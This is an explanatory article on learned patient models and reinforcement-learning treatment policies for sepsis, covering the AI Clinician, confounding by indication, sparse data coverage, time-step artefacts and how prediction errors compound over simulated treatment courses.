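# Learned models of patient dynamics and the treatment policies trained on them when clinical data are limited

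## What is a learned patient model, and how is a treatment policy trained on it?

A learned patient model is a computer model, fitted to medical records, that predicts how a patient's condition will change under a given treatment. Researchers build these models for illnesses in which doctors must repeatedly adjust treatment as the patient responds, for example by deciding how much fluid to give over the next few hours or how much radiation to deliver in the coming weeks. An algorithm can then try sequences of doses on the model and keep those with good predicted outcomes. The result is a treatment policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to each condition the patient may be in. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions whose consequences may appear only later.

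Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In intensive care, doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. Traditionally they give fluids first, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, and add vasopressors if the pressure stays too low. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, says the balance between the two is still under debate. It reports a hospital mortality of over 40 per cent for septic shock, the stage at which fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure.

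### States, doses and values

Reinforcement learning describes treatment as a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in a *state*, which summarizes information such as age, blood pressure, laboratory values and drugs received so far. The doctor takes an *action*, here a dose, and the patient moves to a new state. A *reward* is a number assigned to what happens, for example a positive number for survival and a negative one for death. The *transition model*, or patient-dynamics model, gives the probability of each possible next state for a given current state and dose. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything in the patient's past that matters.

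A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each dose in each state. The clinicians' policy describes the doctors' recorded choices in the same form, for example that 30 per cent of them gave no vasopressor in a given state. A *rollout* is a simulated course of treatment. The policy selects a dose, the transition model produces the next state, and this repeats until the simulated patient leaves the unit, dies or reaches a set number of steps.

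The aim is the policy with the largest expected discounted reward, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, τ is one course of treatment, H is its last step, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the courses that the policy could produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the same sum for a patient who starts there. The value of a dose in a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the patient is likely to end up:

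$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V^\pi(s')\right]$$

T is the transition model, and s′ is the next state. In the definition, T describes how real patients respond. A researcher who has only records must replace T with an estimate, so the algorithm maximises a quantity defined by the estimate rather than by the true T.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from MIMIC-III, an open database of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital for the years 2001 to 2012, and selected 17,083 admissions with sepsis. When Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the system from the published code for *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), they got 20,090.

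For each admission, the researchers took up to about three days of data around the onset of sepsis and divided it into four-hour steps of 48 variables each. Within each step, they averaged multiple heart-rate readings and summed urine output. They filled gaps by carrying the last reading forward for a limited time, then used values from similar patients for the gaps that remained.

With 48 variables, almost every patient is unique, so there are too few matching cases to count how often something happens. The researchers therefore used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups similar records around central points, to sort all the four-hour steps into 750 groups. Each group became one state, and a stay in intensive care became a sequence of states that ended in one of two further states, survival or death. They also divided the total fluid volume and the highest vasopressor dose in each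 step into five levels each, none or one of four quartiles, which makes 25 treatment combinations.

The transition model was a table of counts. Suppose doctors gave one dose combination 40 times in state 212, and four hours later the patient was in state 87 30 times and in state 401 10 times. The estimated transition probabilities are then 0.75 and 0.25. If state 87 has a value of 80 and state 401 a value of 20, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the value of that dose combination in state 212 is 0.99 × (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20), or about 64. As a precaution, the researchers barred the policy from choosing any dose combination that doctors had given fewer than five times in a given state.

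The researchers assigned rewards only at the end, plus 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so a death nineteen steps away still counted about 83 per cent as much as an immediate one. They found the policy using policy iteration, which starts with random doses, computes the value of every state under them, switches each state to its highest-valued dose, and repeats until no dose changes. The table was small enough for a computer to calculate the averages exactly, without rollouts. The researchers built 500 versions from different clusterings and kept the one with the best conservative estimate of its value.

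The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals, patients had received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have given them 30 per cent of the time. The policy is optimal for the table, but the researchers could assess whether it would benefit patients only by off-policy evaluation, which makes an estimate from records of what doctors had done.

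Researchers can also use the table to simulate patients. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) simulated 2.5 million courses of treatment under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. The match is close, but the simulated doses followed the clinicians' habits, for which the table has the most data. It is therefore little evidence that the table is accurate for a policy that departs from those habits. When Ji and colleagues simulated the learned policy, they found patients leaving intensive care implausibly early. The system's developers described it as "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device.

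### Learning with a model and without one

The AI Clinician is an example of *model-based* learning: first estimate how patients change, then look for a policy inside the estimate. *Model-free* learning skips the first stage. It takes each recorded step, consisting of a state, a dose, a reward and a next state, and uses it to correct a running estimate of what the dose is worth. In Q-learning, the commonest version, the correction is

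$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

where α sets the size of the adjustment and a′ runs over the doses available at the next step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) applied a neural-network form of this method to sepsis. Such a system outputs a score for each dose. It contains no forecast of the patient's blood pressure tomorrow morning, so a doctor who doubts the score has no predicted course to examine.

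Model-free methods have nevertheless dominated clinical work. Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *medDreamer*, attribute this to the methods' simplicity and to how little they assume about how patients change, but object that they stay tied to what doctors did in the past and cannot explore alternatives. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, thought model-based methods were harder, because the model has to predict transitions accurately, but could need less data.

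Learning a patient model first makes better use of limited data for two reasons. A survival reward arrives only once per stay, whereas every four-hour step supplies dozens of measurements that a transition model can learn from. Once the model is trained, one record can also serve as the starting point for any number of simulated courses. Raghu and colleagues started with a copy of the clinicians' policy. They drew a patient from the database and let the policy treat the simulated patient for ten steps from the recorded state. They then adjusted the policy slightly and repeated the process with a new draw.

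The other attraction of a learned patient model is safety. Reinforcement learning ordinarily works by trial and error, so a partly trained policy acts in the real world and makes mistakes there. Levine and colleagues consider it out of the question to let such a policy treat patients. Medicine therefore relies on *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of records and no further trial and error on patients. Model-free methods can also work offline, but a model lets the algorithm try treatments and make mistakes in simulation.

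However, simulating more courses from the same record adds no new information about how people respond to vasopressors, because the model only recombines what it learned from the original data. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, accepts that a simulator can make better use of scarce samples but warns that a wrong one can amplify bias.

### How far the records stretch

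The datasets differ in size. Radiotherapy researchers have had data from only about a hundred trial patients, which is fewer than the number of states in the AI Clinician. The sepsis studies have between 17,000 and about 20,000 intensive-care stays.

Twenty thousand stays provide less data than it sounds. At 14.42 steps per stay, they hold roughly 290,000 steps. The AI Clinician's table has 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and dose, so each gets about 15 observations on average, or 12 after the researchers set aside a fifth of the data for validation. The researchers have to use those 12 observations to estimate the chances of reaching any of 752 next states.

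The average also overstates how much data many entries in the table have, because doctors do not choose all doses equally often. Twenty of the 25 dose combinations include a vasopressor, but only 35 per cent of the admissions in the original study received one at any point. Ji and colleagues examined one state, with mostly normal clinical values, that appears 632 times in the training data. Doctors' most frequent choice in that state was a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, which they gave 161 times. They gave a combination with far more of both drugs only six times. Six observations clear the cut-off of five but are too few to estimate the death rate precisely. Even if the true death rate were 39 per cent, all six patients would survive about one time in twenty.

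Deaths are even scarcer. In the study by Raghu and colleagues, 2,315 of the 17,898 patients died in hospital, and every conclusion about which doses save lives has to come from comparing those patients with the rest.

Coarser states would put more observations in each cell but would also treat dissimilar patients as the same. Komorowski and colleagues chose 750 states as a compromise because they expected more than 1,000 to leave many nearly empty. *Coverage* is how well the records represent each treatment in each kind of patient. If the doctors' decisions did not provide coverage, no choice of grid can create it.

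### What has replaced the count table

Neural networks ease the problem of empty cells because they take measurements as numbers instead of sorting patients into groups, so what happened at one blood pressure informs the prediction for a slightly lower one. Raghu and colleagues trained a network to predict the change in a patient's state over the next four hours from the current and three preceding steps. On patients held out of training, its mean squared error was 0.171, against 0.195 for linear regression, a modest gain for a more complex model. A recurrent network, which retains information from earlier in the stay, reached 0.122, but they rejected it because it did badly in the early steps, where a rollout begins.

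Later designs predict a compressed version of the patient's state instead of the measurements themselves. These are called latent *world models*, a term from robotics and game playing. Xu and colleagues designed theirs for hospital records, in which a blood test is often missing because nobody saw a reason to order it. Their network receives the measurements along with the time since each was last taken. It learns to estimate the patient's compressed state both with and without the new measurements, and training brings the two estimates closer together. After training, the part of the network that doesn't need new measurements can simulate the patient step by step.

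Researchers have used language models in two ways. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses one as the policy. The language model proposes several doses, queries a separate transition model for the likely response to each, and then prescribes one. The transition model is a small recurrent network fitted to 20,092 stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and making it larger brought no significant benefit. The paper keeps the four-hour steps and five-by-five dose grid that the AI Clinician used in 2018.

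Other groups train a language model, or something built like one, on the records themselves, so that it continues a patient's history event by event. The appeal of this approach is its scale. Delphi-2M, cited in *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), learned from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study and can generate up to 20 years of synthetic medical history. But Liu and colleagues point out that the records reflect coding practice, access to care and doctors' behaviour as well as the disease. These models also generally treat a prescription as one more event to predict. They therefore forecast the doctor's next order along with the patient's next symptom, whereas searching for a policy requires setting the order and predicting what follows.

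To predict future scans, such as one of a tumour after treatment, researchers use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Liu and colleagues and Fan and colleagues describe all these architectures with the same expression, the probability of the next state given the present state and the action, which is also what the AI Clinician's table held. Fan and colleagues use it to distinguish transition models from risk scores, which predict an outcome, and policies, which name a treatment. A transition model produces a new state that can be used as the next input. They screened 1,455 publications and found 14 that met their strict definition of a medical world model. Most of the work in the field was retrospective, confined to one task or preclinical.

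## Why are models estimated from patient records wrong?

Some errors in a patient model come from having too few patients. One is sampling noise. A death rate estimated from six patients, for example, can differ greatly from the true rate by chance. Another is overfitting, in which a flexible model fits these chance patterns as if they held for patients in general. Using data from more patients reduces both errors, and researchers can detect overfitting by testing the model on patients left out of training.

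Other errors do not shrink as the database grows. If doctors respond to a sign that nobody records, or if four-hour averages obscure the order of events, adding a million hospital stays recorded in the same way will not remove the distortion. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal it, because the same doctors treated those patients and the same software processed their records. A model can therefore predict held-out records well and still be wrong about what would happen if a policy changed the dose.

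### Confounding by indication

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who die more often. Treatment is therefore associated with death in the records, even when it prevents deaths. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*.

Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with mild illness and 500 with severe illness, and doctors treat 50 of the mild cases and 450 of the severe ones. Treatment lowers the death rate from 4 to 2 per cent in mild cases and from 60 to 40 per cent in severe ones.

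| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50 | 1 (2%) | 450 | 18 (4%) |
| Severe | 450 | 180 (40%) | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| All | 500 | 181 (36.2%) | 500 | 48 (9.6%) |

The treatment helps both groups, yet the death rate is almost four times as high among treated patients. A transition model whose state omits severity can use only the bottom row, so it learns that treatment increases the risk of death. The best policy under that model is to treat nobody, which would raise deaths in the real hospital from 229 to 320.

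The bottom row misleads because the treated group is 10 per cent mild and 90 per cent severe:

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{treated})=0.1\times0.02+0.9\times0.40=0.362$$

A prediction of what would happen if doctors treated everyone has to use the mix of patients in the whole hospital, which is half and half. That gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 21 per cent, compared with 32 per cent if they treated no one. Statisticians call this correction adjustment, and it is possible only if the database records severity.

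If the analysis omits severity, a larger database makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 1,000 patients, the gap of 26.6 percentage points between treated and untreated patients has a margin of error of about 5 points. With 100,000, the margin would be about half a point. More patients do help once the analysis includes severity. Only one death is expected among the 50 treated patients with mild illness, but by chance there will be two or more about a quarter of the time. In those cases the treatment would look no better than doing nothing, an error that a larger sample would correct.

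*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) defines a confounder as any variable that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Confounders are harder to deal with when treatment is sequential, because doctors reconsider the dose each time the patient changes. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the condition the data must meet, which epidemiologists call sequential exchangeability. At every decision, the state must contain all the information that influenced the doctors and also bears on the outcome. Researchers cannot confirm this from the records alone, because the records do not show what information is missing.

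### Coverage

Adjustment compares similar patients who received different treatments, so the records have to contain such patients. In the example, 50 severe patients went untreated. If doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, the records could not have shown that 60 per cent of them die without treatment.

The more closely doctors follow a hospital protocol, the less evidence patient records contain about alternative treatments. Cases where doctors depart from the protocol are not ideal evidence either, because the doctors often have a reason that may not be in the database.

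Intensive-care doctors also change several parts of a treatment together, as *Intervention Granularity Matters* (2026) explains. For example, they choose a ventilator's settings as one configuration. A researcher can use a model to predict what would happen if only one setting changed, but the records may contain no patient with a similar combination of settings.

One response to poor coverage is to exclude rare treatments. The AI Clinician's cut-off was five uses in a given state. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), a public sepsis simulator built from the records of about 17,000 patients, raised it to 20. For compatibility with standard software, the simulator still accepts rarer doses, but it responds with the average result of the more common doses in that state. A policy therefore gains nothing by choosing rare doses, and the simulated response to a rare dose contains no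 information about that dose. The developers warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice.

Another response is to reduce the number of treatment options. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) cuts the usual 25 dose combinations to nine so that each would have enough data. The drawback is that the model treats a wider range of doses as the same.

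### Can a model detect the effect of treatment?

Park, Sivaraman and Perer, in *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (ICLR workshop, 2024), tested whether doctors' doses in sepsis records vary enough for a model to learn from. They reasoned that if the doses vary and make a difference, adding them to a model's inputs should improve its predictions.

The researchers used data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and a multi-hospital database, with about 2.06 million hourly steps. They trained 81 transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the change in one of three severity scores 6, 12 or 18 hours ahead. Some received both the patient's state and the fluid and vasopressor doses over the coming hours, some only the state, and some only the doses. The researchers then tested each network with the real doses, with all doses set to zero, with the real doses shuffled at random,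 and with the average dose throughout.

Shuffling the doses made almost no difference to the prediction errors, though it should make the predictions of a model that relies on doses much worse. The errors with real, zero and shuffled doses differed by at most 0.05 standard deviations for two of the severity scores and 0.1 for the third, SOFA, which measures organ failure. Using the average dose gave larger errors, probably because hardly any patient receives a constant amount of both drugs. With the real doses, networks trained on doses and states predicted about as well as networks trained on states alone.

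The records may contain a treatment effect that the networks failed to find. Park and colleagues accept that a better description of treatment, for example one that included antibiotics and ventilation, might reveal it. Average prediction error can also miss such an effect. If the doses accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes, including them would reduce an error of one standard deviation by only about 0.025, well within the differences the study treated as negligible. Confounding could also hide an effect if a drug helps but doctors give it to patients who are about to get worse.

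Park and colleagues favour the other reading, that the recorded variation is too small to show an effect. Networks trained to predict the doses from the patient's state did so poorly, especially for fluids. Patients who looked similar in the data therefore received different doses, but their outcomes did not visibly differ. Several doses may work about equally well for the same patient, in which case unrecorded differences between patients, or chance, explain most of what happens next.

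Both readings are a problem for a policy trained on such a model. If the model has missed the effect, its ranking of doses is unreliable. If the doses that doctors use are about equally good, choosing among them brings little benefit, and the records cannot show whether doses outside that range would be better.

The predictions of some newer models depend much more on treatment. *PatientWM* (2026) reports that removing treatments from its model's inputs lowered the AUROC from 0.797 to 0.607 on seven outcomes. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Restricting the model to laboratory values lowered the AUROC to 0.587, so the model also depended heavily on its other inputs. Treatment data can also improve a prediction even if the model has not captured the treatment's effect, because a doctor who starts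 a vasopressor has already judged that the patient is in danger.

*Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that changing the treatments given to the model changed the patient's simulated course. The model therefore doesn't ignore treatment, but the simulated course could still change in the wrong direction. Fan and colleagues warn that differences between such simulated courses may come from how doctors selected patients for treatment, or from incomplete treatment records.

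### What the database leaves out

Doctors know things about their patients that the database doesn't record. Two patients may have the same 48 measurements while one has cold, mottled skin and worries the nurse. Reinforcement-learning researchers call a patient's state *partially observed* when the data omit such information. If the doctor treats the patient with mottled skin more heavily, the unrecorded difference affects the model as severity does in the worked example. A network that summarises the patient's history can help only if the unrecorded condition affected earlier measurements.

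A model can be seriously wrong when its data omit decisions to stop treatment. The policies that Nanayakkara and colleagues trained consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these drugs about 40 per cent of the time on average, and much less often in the last ten hours. The researchers note that families often decide, after talking to the doctors, to end extraordinary measures, and that the data did not include these decisions. The records show the drug stopping and the patient dying, but not the decision, so a model can wrongly learn that stopping the drug caused the death.

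Measurements are also often missing for a reason. Doctors order a lactate test, which can show that tissues are short of oxygen, when they suspect a patient is deteriorating. The AI Clinician's developers filled such gaps with estimates, a step called *imputation*. If the last lactate reading was normal and the program carries it forward for several hours, a patient who was getting worse will look stable when treatment starts, and the next test will make the deterioration appear to follow the treatment. Filling gaps with values from similar patients makes unusual patients look typical. Park and colleagues caution that imputation may have made the patients and treatments in their study look more consistent than they were.

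Recorded treatments may also differ from what patients received, and *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) lists delayed charting, documentation mistakes and administrative coding as reasons. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that a missing entry usually looks like a lower dose. If a patient recovers after a litre of fluid that nobody entered, the model learns to associate recovery with giving no fluid. Records that stop before the patient's stay ends cause another distortion that a policy can exploit.

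### What a four-hour step does to a fast-acting drug

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady at 70 mmHg for one four-hour step and falls to 50 at the start of the next. An hour later a nurse starts a vasopressor, which brings the pressure back to 70 within half an hour, and it stays there. The drug has raised the pressure by 20 mmHg, but the average for the second step is about 64, lower than the first step's average of 70.

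Most sepsis studies follow the AI Clinician in taking the state and the dose from the same time step. In the model's data, therefore, a patient with a pressure of 64 receives a vasopressor and has a pressure of 70 in the next step. The data no longer show the fall to 50, so the drug appears to raise the pressure by 6 instead of 20.

Researchers can keep the drug's effect out of the starting state by pairing each state with the dose given in the following step. In this example, that makes the estimate worse. The patient's blood pressure starts at 70 and averages 64 during the step in which the nurse gave the drug, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure.

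Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this kind of reversal occurs in the records of intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell within the same time step, processing the data into fixed steps reversed their order in over 70 per cent of cases, so that the reading that prompted the adjustment appeared to be its result. Longer steps made the problem more common and averaged away episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

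Schulam and Saria showed that averaging readings over time causes confounding, because it discards the individual readings that doctors responded to. They simulated a system in which an action was more likely after low readings, then fitted models to averages over longer and longer steps. The models with the two longest steps estimated the opposite of the action's true effect. When the actions did not depend on the readings, every model estimated the effect accurately. A continuous-time model, which keeps each reading and the time it was taken, was accurate in both cases. However, the researchers made the test easier by giving the models every property of the system except the effect of the action.

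### How much the design choices change a policy

Lu and colleagues examined how much such choices can change the final recommendations. They used the records of 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and a model-free system, which depends on the same kind of records as a transition model. They changed one part of the design at a time and compared the resulting policies.

| Design | Share of steps in which the policy gave no vasopressor |
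|---|---|
| Original: one-hour steps, with treatment history | 40% |
| Treatment history left out | 0% |
| Four-hour steps | 29% |
| A similar type of recurrent network | 23% |
| Five different random starting points | 27% to 48% |

Doctors gave no vasopressor in 84 per cent of one-hour steps and 74 per cent of four-hour steps. Policies trained from different random starting points had similar estimated values, so the estimates were no basis for choosing among them.

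A plausible explanation for the treatment history result is that patients who have already received a lot of fluid or vasopressor benefit less from more, tend to do worse, and are less likely to get another dose. A model without that history treats them as comparable to patients who have had little treatment, so further treatment looks better than it is. Confounding can therefore make a treatment look too good as well as too harmful. The original policy also gave vasopressors to patients with low SOFA scores five to seven times as often as doctors did, but rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors commonly used. Lu and colleagues suspected that the system had not adjusted properly for severity.

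Later work has concentrated on the time step. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps. It compares steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays, again with model-free policies. The error in predicting the next step's measurements rose from 0.229 with one-hour steps to 0.436 with eight-hour steps. Part of that rise is unavoidable because predicting further ahead is harder. A model with shorter steps also has to make more predictions to cover the same period.

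Sun and Tang found that policies with one- and two-hour steps were the most stable overall, but the evidence that these policies are better for patients is weak. Using the more reliable of their two training methods, Sun and Tang estimated a value for 16 combinations of policy and test data. The confidence interval included the clinicians' value in 15 of them.

Neither study could check its policies against the true effects of treatment. Frost and colleagues could, because they used a diabetes simulator that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They generated records from 30 virtual patients with irregular times between decisions, trained three model-free algorithms on them, and tested the resulting policies in the simulator. Every policy trained with four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions had produced the data. The two reinforcement-learning algorithms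 did substantially better than that clinician when trained on the original timings. The simulated decision times were random, whereas real ones depend on the patient's condition, so the effect could be larger or smaller in hospitals.

### What trial records can and cannot fix

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance, so the severity of a patient's illness cannot influence which treatment they receive. This removes confounding, but only for the treatments the trial randomised.

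Suppose a lung-cancer trial randomly assigns 100 patients to a standard or a higher total dose of radiation. Comparing the two groups gives an unconfounded estimate of the effect of assignment. An adaptive policy needs more specific estimates, such as the effect of raising the dose in week four for a patient whose tumour has shrunk by a third. If doctors in the trial could adjust the dose during treatment, they would hold back radiation from patients with inflamed lungs and continue it for patients who were coping well. Those adjustments would not be random, so a model trained on them would again be subject to confounding by indication.

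A strict protocol that forbids adjustments would prevent this, but everyone in a group would then follow the same schedule. With two groups, the records would show only how patients respond to two schedules, and the model would have to extrapolate to any policy that switches between them.

A trial can solve both problems by randomising patients again at each decision, but this leaves few patients on each schedule. With two possible doses at each of three decisions, there are eight schedules, so 100 patients provide about 12 for each. Dividing those patients by whether their tumours shrank makes the groups smaller still.

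## How do small errors grow over a simulated course of treatment?

A transition model that predicts blood pressure four hours ahead normally starts from a measured value. In a rollout, only the first prediction starts from a measurement. Each later one starts from the model's previous output, so an error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. The resulting growth of error along the rollout is called *compounding error*. How fast the error grows depends on the size of the one-step error and on how strongly a patient's next state depends on the current one.

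### How far a predicted blood pressure can drift

Suppose a model's prediction is off by at most e when it starts from the true blood pressure. Suppose also that when two patients receive the same dose, the difference between their pressures four hours later is at most L times the initial difference. At L = 0.9, a difference of 10 mmHg shrinks to 9 or less, and at L = 1.1 it can grow to 11.

Let $E_n$ be the gap between the simulated and the true pressure after n steps. At the next step the model adds a new error of at most e, and the existing gap carries over, multiplied by at most L:

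$$E_{n+1}\le e+L\,E_n$$

The rollout starts from a measured state, so $E_1$ is at most e, $E_2$ is at most e + Le, and $E_3$ is at most e + Le + L²e. After H steps,

$$E_H\le e\left(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1}\right)=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

At *L* = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the sum is *H* × *e*. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general form of this bound that also covers models whose predictions are probabilities. *L* can be the smaller of the real system's sensitivity and the model's. They also showed that the error can reach the bound when the system is linear and has no randomness.

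The table below applies the formula to a one-step error of 1 mmHg and four-hour steps. The last column assumes that the errors are independent, equally likely to be too high or too low, and have a standard deviation of 1 mmHg, a milder assumption than the worst case.

| Sensitivity L | Largest error after 10 steps (40 hours) | Largest error after 20 steps (80 hours) | Typical error after 20 steps if errors are random |
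|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 mmHg | 8.8 mmHg | 2.3 mmHg |
| 1.0 | 10 mmHg | 20 mmHg | 4.5 mmHg |
| 1.1 | 15.9 mmHg | 57.3 mmHg | 14.5 mmHg |

An error of 9 mmHg could change a decision about vasopressors, and an error of 57 mmHg would make the prediction useless. The model has the same one-step accuracy in all three rows, so a researcher who tests only one-step predictions cannot tell which row applies.

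The last column is so much lower because random errors partly cancel, but errors caused by confounding do not. A model that underestimates the effect of a vasopressor is wrong in the same direction every time the policy gives the drug, so the error in its rollouts grows towards the worst case.

The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. At L = 1.1, an error of 1 mmHg in the first step grows to 6.1 mmHg by the twentieth, whereas at L = 0.9 it shrinks to 0.14 mmHg. For an unstable patient, accuracy therefore matters more in the first few hours than later. Averaging the error over all the steps in a test set hides this difference.

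### When the body damps an error and when it amplifies one

A healthy body keeps many measurements near a set level. If blood pressure falls, sensors in the arteries trigger a faster heartbeat and tighter blood vessels, which raise it again. Two people whose blood pressures start 10 mmHg apart will probably be closer together four hours later. In this case L is below 1, and if a model has learned this tendency, its predictions will move back towards the normal range after an error.

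In a deteriorating patient, the same kind of link can instead amplify a fall in blood pressure. Low pressure reduces the blood supply to the heart muscle, the heart pumps less strongly, and the pressure falls further. Two patients who differ slightly at noon may differ greatly by evening because only one has entered this spiral. A simulation that starts with the blood pressure a few mmHg too high can therefore predict recovery for a patient who would have died.

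Sensitivity also varies between measurements in the same patient. A running total, such as fluid intake minus fluid loss, has L = 1. If the model overestimates urine output by 100 millilitres in one step, the total stays 100 millilitres too low until another error offsets it.

The bound compares the simulation and the patient under one fixed sequence of doses. A policy chooses each dose based on the current state, so an error in the simulated state can also change the treatment. Suppose the simulated blood pressure is 72 mmHg when a real patient treated in the same way would be at 60. The policy withholds a vasopressor from the simulated patient but would have given it to the real one, and the two courses then differ in treatment as well as state. This feedback can also narrow the gap between the courses, because a policy that aims for a target pressure tends to push both towards it.

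Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested what governs the growth of error in practice. They built artificial systems with three variables and a parameter that controls stability, much like L. They trained neural networks on 100 simulated runs of each system and tested them on 100 others. In clearly stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level instead of compounding. Accuracy fell quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones the error grew too fast to plot.

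Other features mattered less. Random noise raised the error without making it grow faster. Increasing the number of variables from 3 to 81 made little difference when the researchers kept the system's stability similar. The choice of network had some effect, but the best network differed between simulated robots. A linear model, and even a rule that always predicted zero, often had errors comparable to those of the neural networks.

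These systems were robots and equations, and nobody has measured L for a patient with septic shock. If the result carries over to patients, long simulations will be most accurate for those who would stay stable under almost any reasonable treatment, and least accurate for those whose survival depends on the dose.

A simulation's error can also level off because its predictions are already no better than guessing the average, so there is little accuracy left to lose. Lambert and colleagues note that in most of their examples, the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for control.

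They also found that, on data from a small flying robot, models with longer time steps were more accurate for a given number of steps, even though those steps covered more time. A simulation of 80 hours needs 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. With L = 1, the one-hour step lowers the bound only if its one-step error is less than a quarter of the four-hour step's. In Sun and Tang's sepsis data, predictions eight hours ahead had less than twice the error of predictions one hour ahead. Hourly steps preserve the order of events better, as the insulin study showed, but a rollout then needs many more steps, and each one can add error.

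### From wrong states to wrong survival rates

An error in predicted blood pressure affects a policy only if it changes the estimated outcome. Researchers can bound the error in estimated survival by measuring how wrong the predicted probabilities are. The *total variation* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If a patient has a 10 per cent chance of going into shock in the next four hours and the model predicts 12 per cent, the total variation is 2 percentage points, provided that shock and no shock are the only outcomes considered.

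Let d be the largest total variation in any one step. Now imagine a simulation of H steps that uses the model throughout, and replace the model's predictions with the true probabilities one step at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution of the next state by at most d. Whatever happens afterwards, it cannot change the chance of survival by more than d either. After H replacements the simulation has become the real process, so

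$$\left|\hat P(\text{survival})-P(\text{survival})\right|\le Hd$$

With d = 2 per cent and 20 steps, the estimated survival rate could be wrong by 40 percentage points. A more careful calculation gives 33 points (1 − 0.98²⁰), because it counts only the first time a simulated course departs from the true one. Asadi and colleagues cite the classic result of this type, the *simulation lemma*, which applies to models with a finite number of states, such as the AI Clinician's table.

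Forty points is a worst case. To come near it, almost every misplaced probability would have to move patients from certain survival to certain death, always in the same direction. Usually a wrong next state is only somewhat better or worse than the right one. If the two differ by 10 points in their chance of survival, the same calculation gives 20 × 0.02 × 10, or 4 points. (An exact identity replaces these assumed differences with the real ones, and the methods that penalise uncertain treatments build on it.)

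Even a 4-point error is large in this field, where the estimated benefit of a new sepsis policy is usually a few percentage points of mortality. Of the 17,898 patients in the study by Raghu and colleagues, 12.9 per cent died in hospital, so a policy that saved all of them would lower mortality by about 13 points. The worst-case error is three times that, and the 4-point error could still make a harmful policy look helpful.

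More data would not easily tighten the guarantee enough to make it useful. To limit the worst case to 2 points over 20 steps, d would have to be 0.1 per cent. Estimating a single probability near one half with a standard error that small takes 250,000 observations, and the AI Clinician's table has about 12 for each combination of state and dose.

The bound grows even faster if the model predicts a reward at every step, such as one for each improvement in a severity score. A mistake in the first step then affects every later reward, and a mistake in the second affects almost as many, so the total grows with H(H − 1)/2, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, the total is 190 times the effect of a single error.

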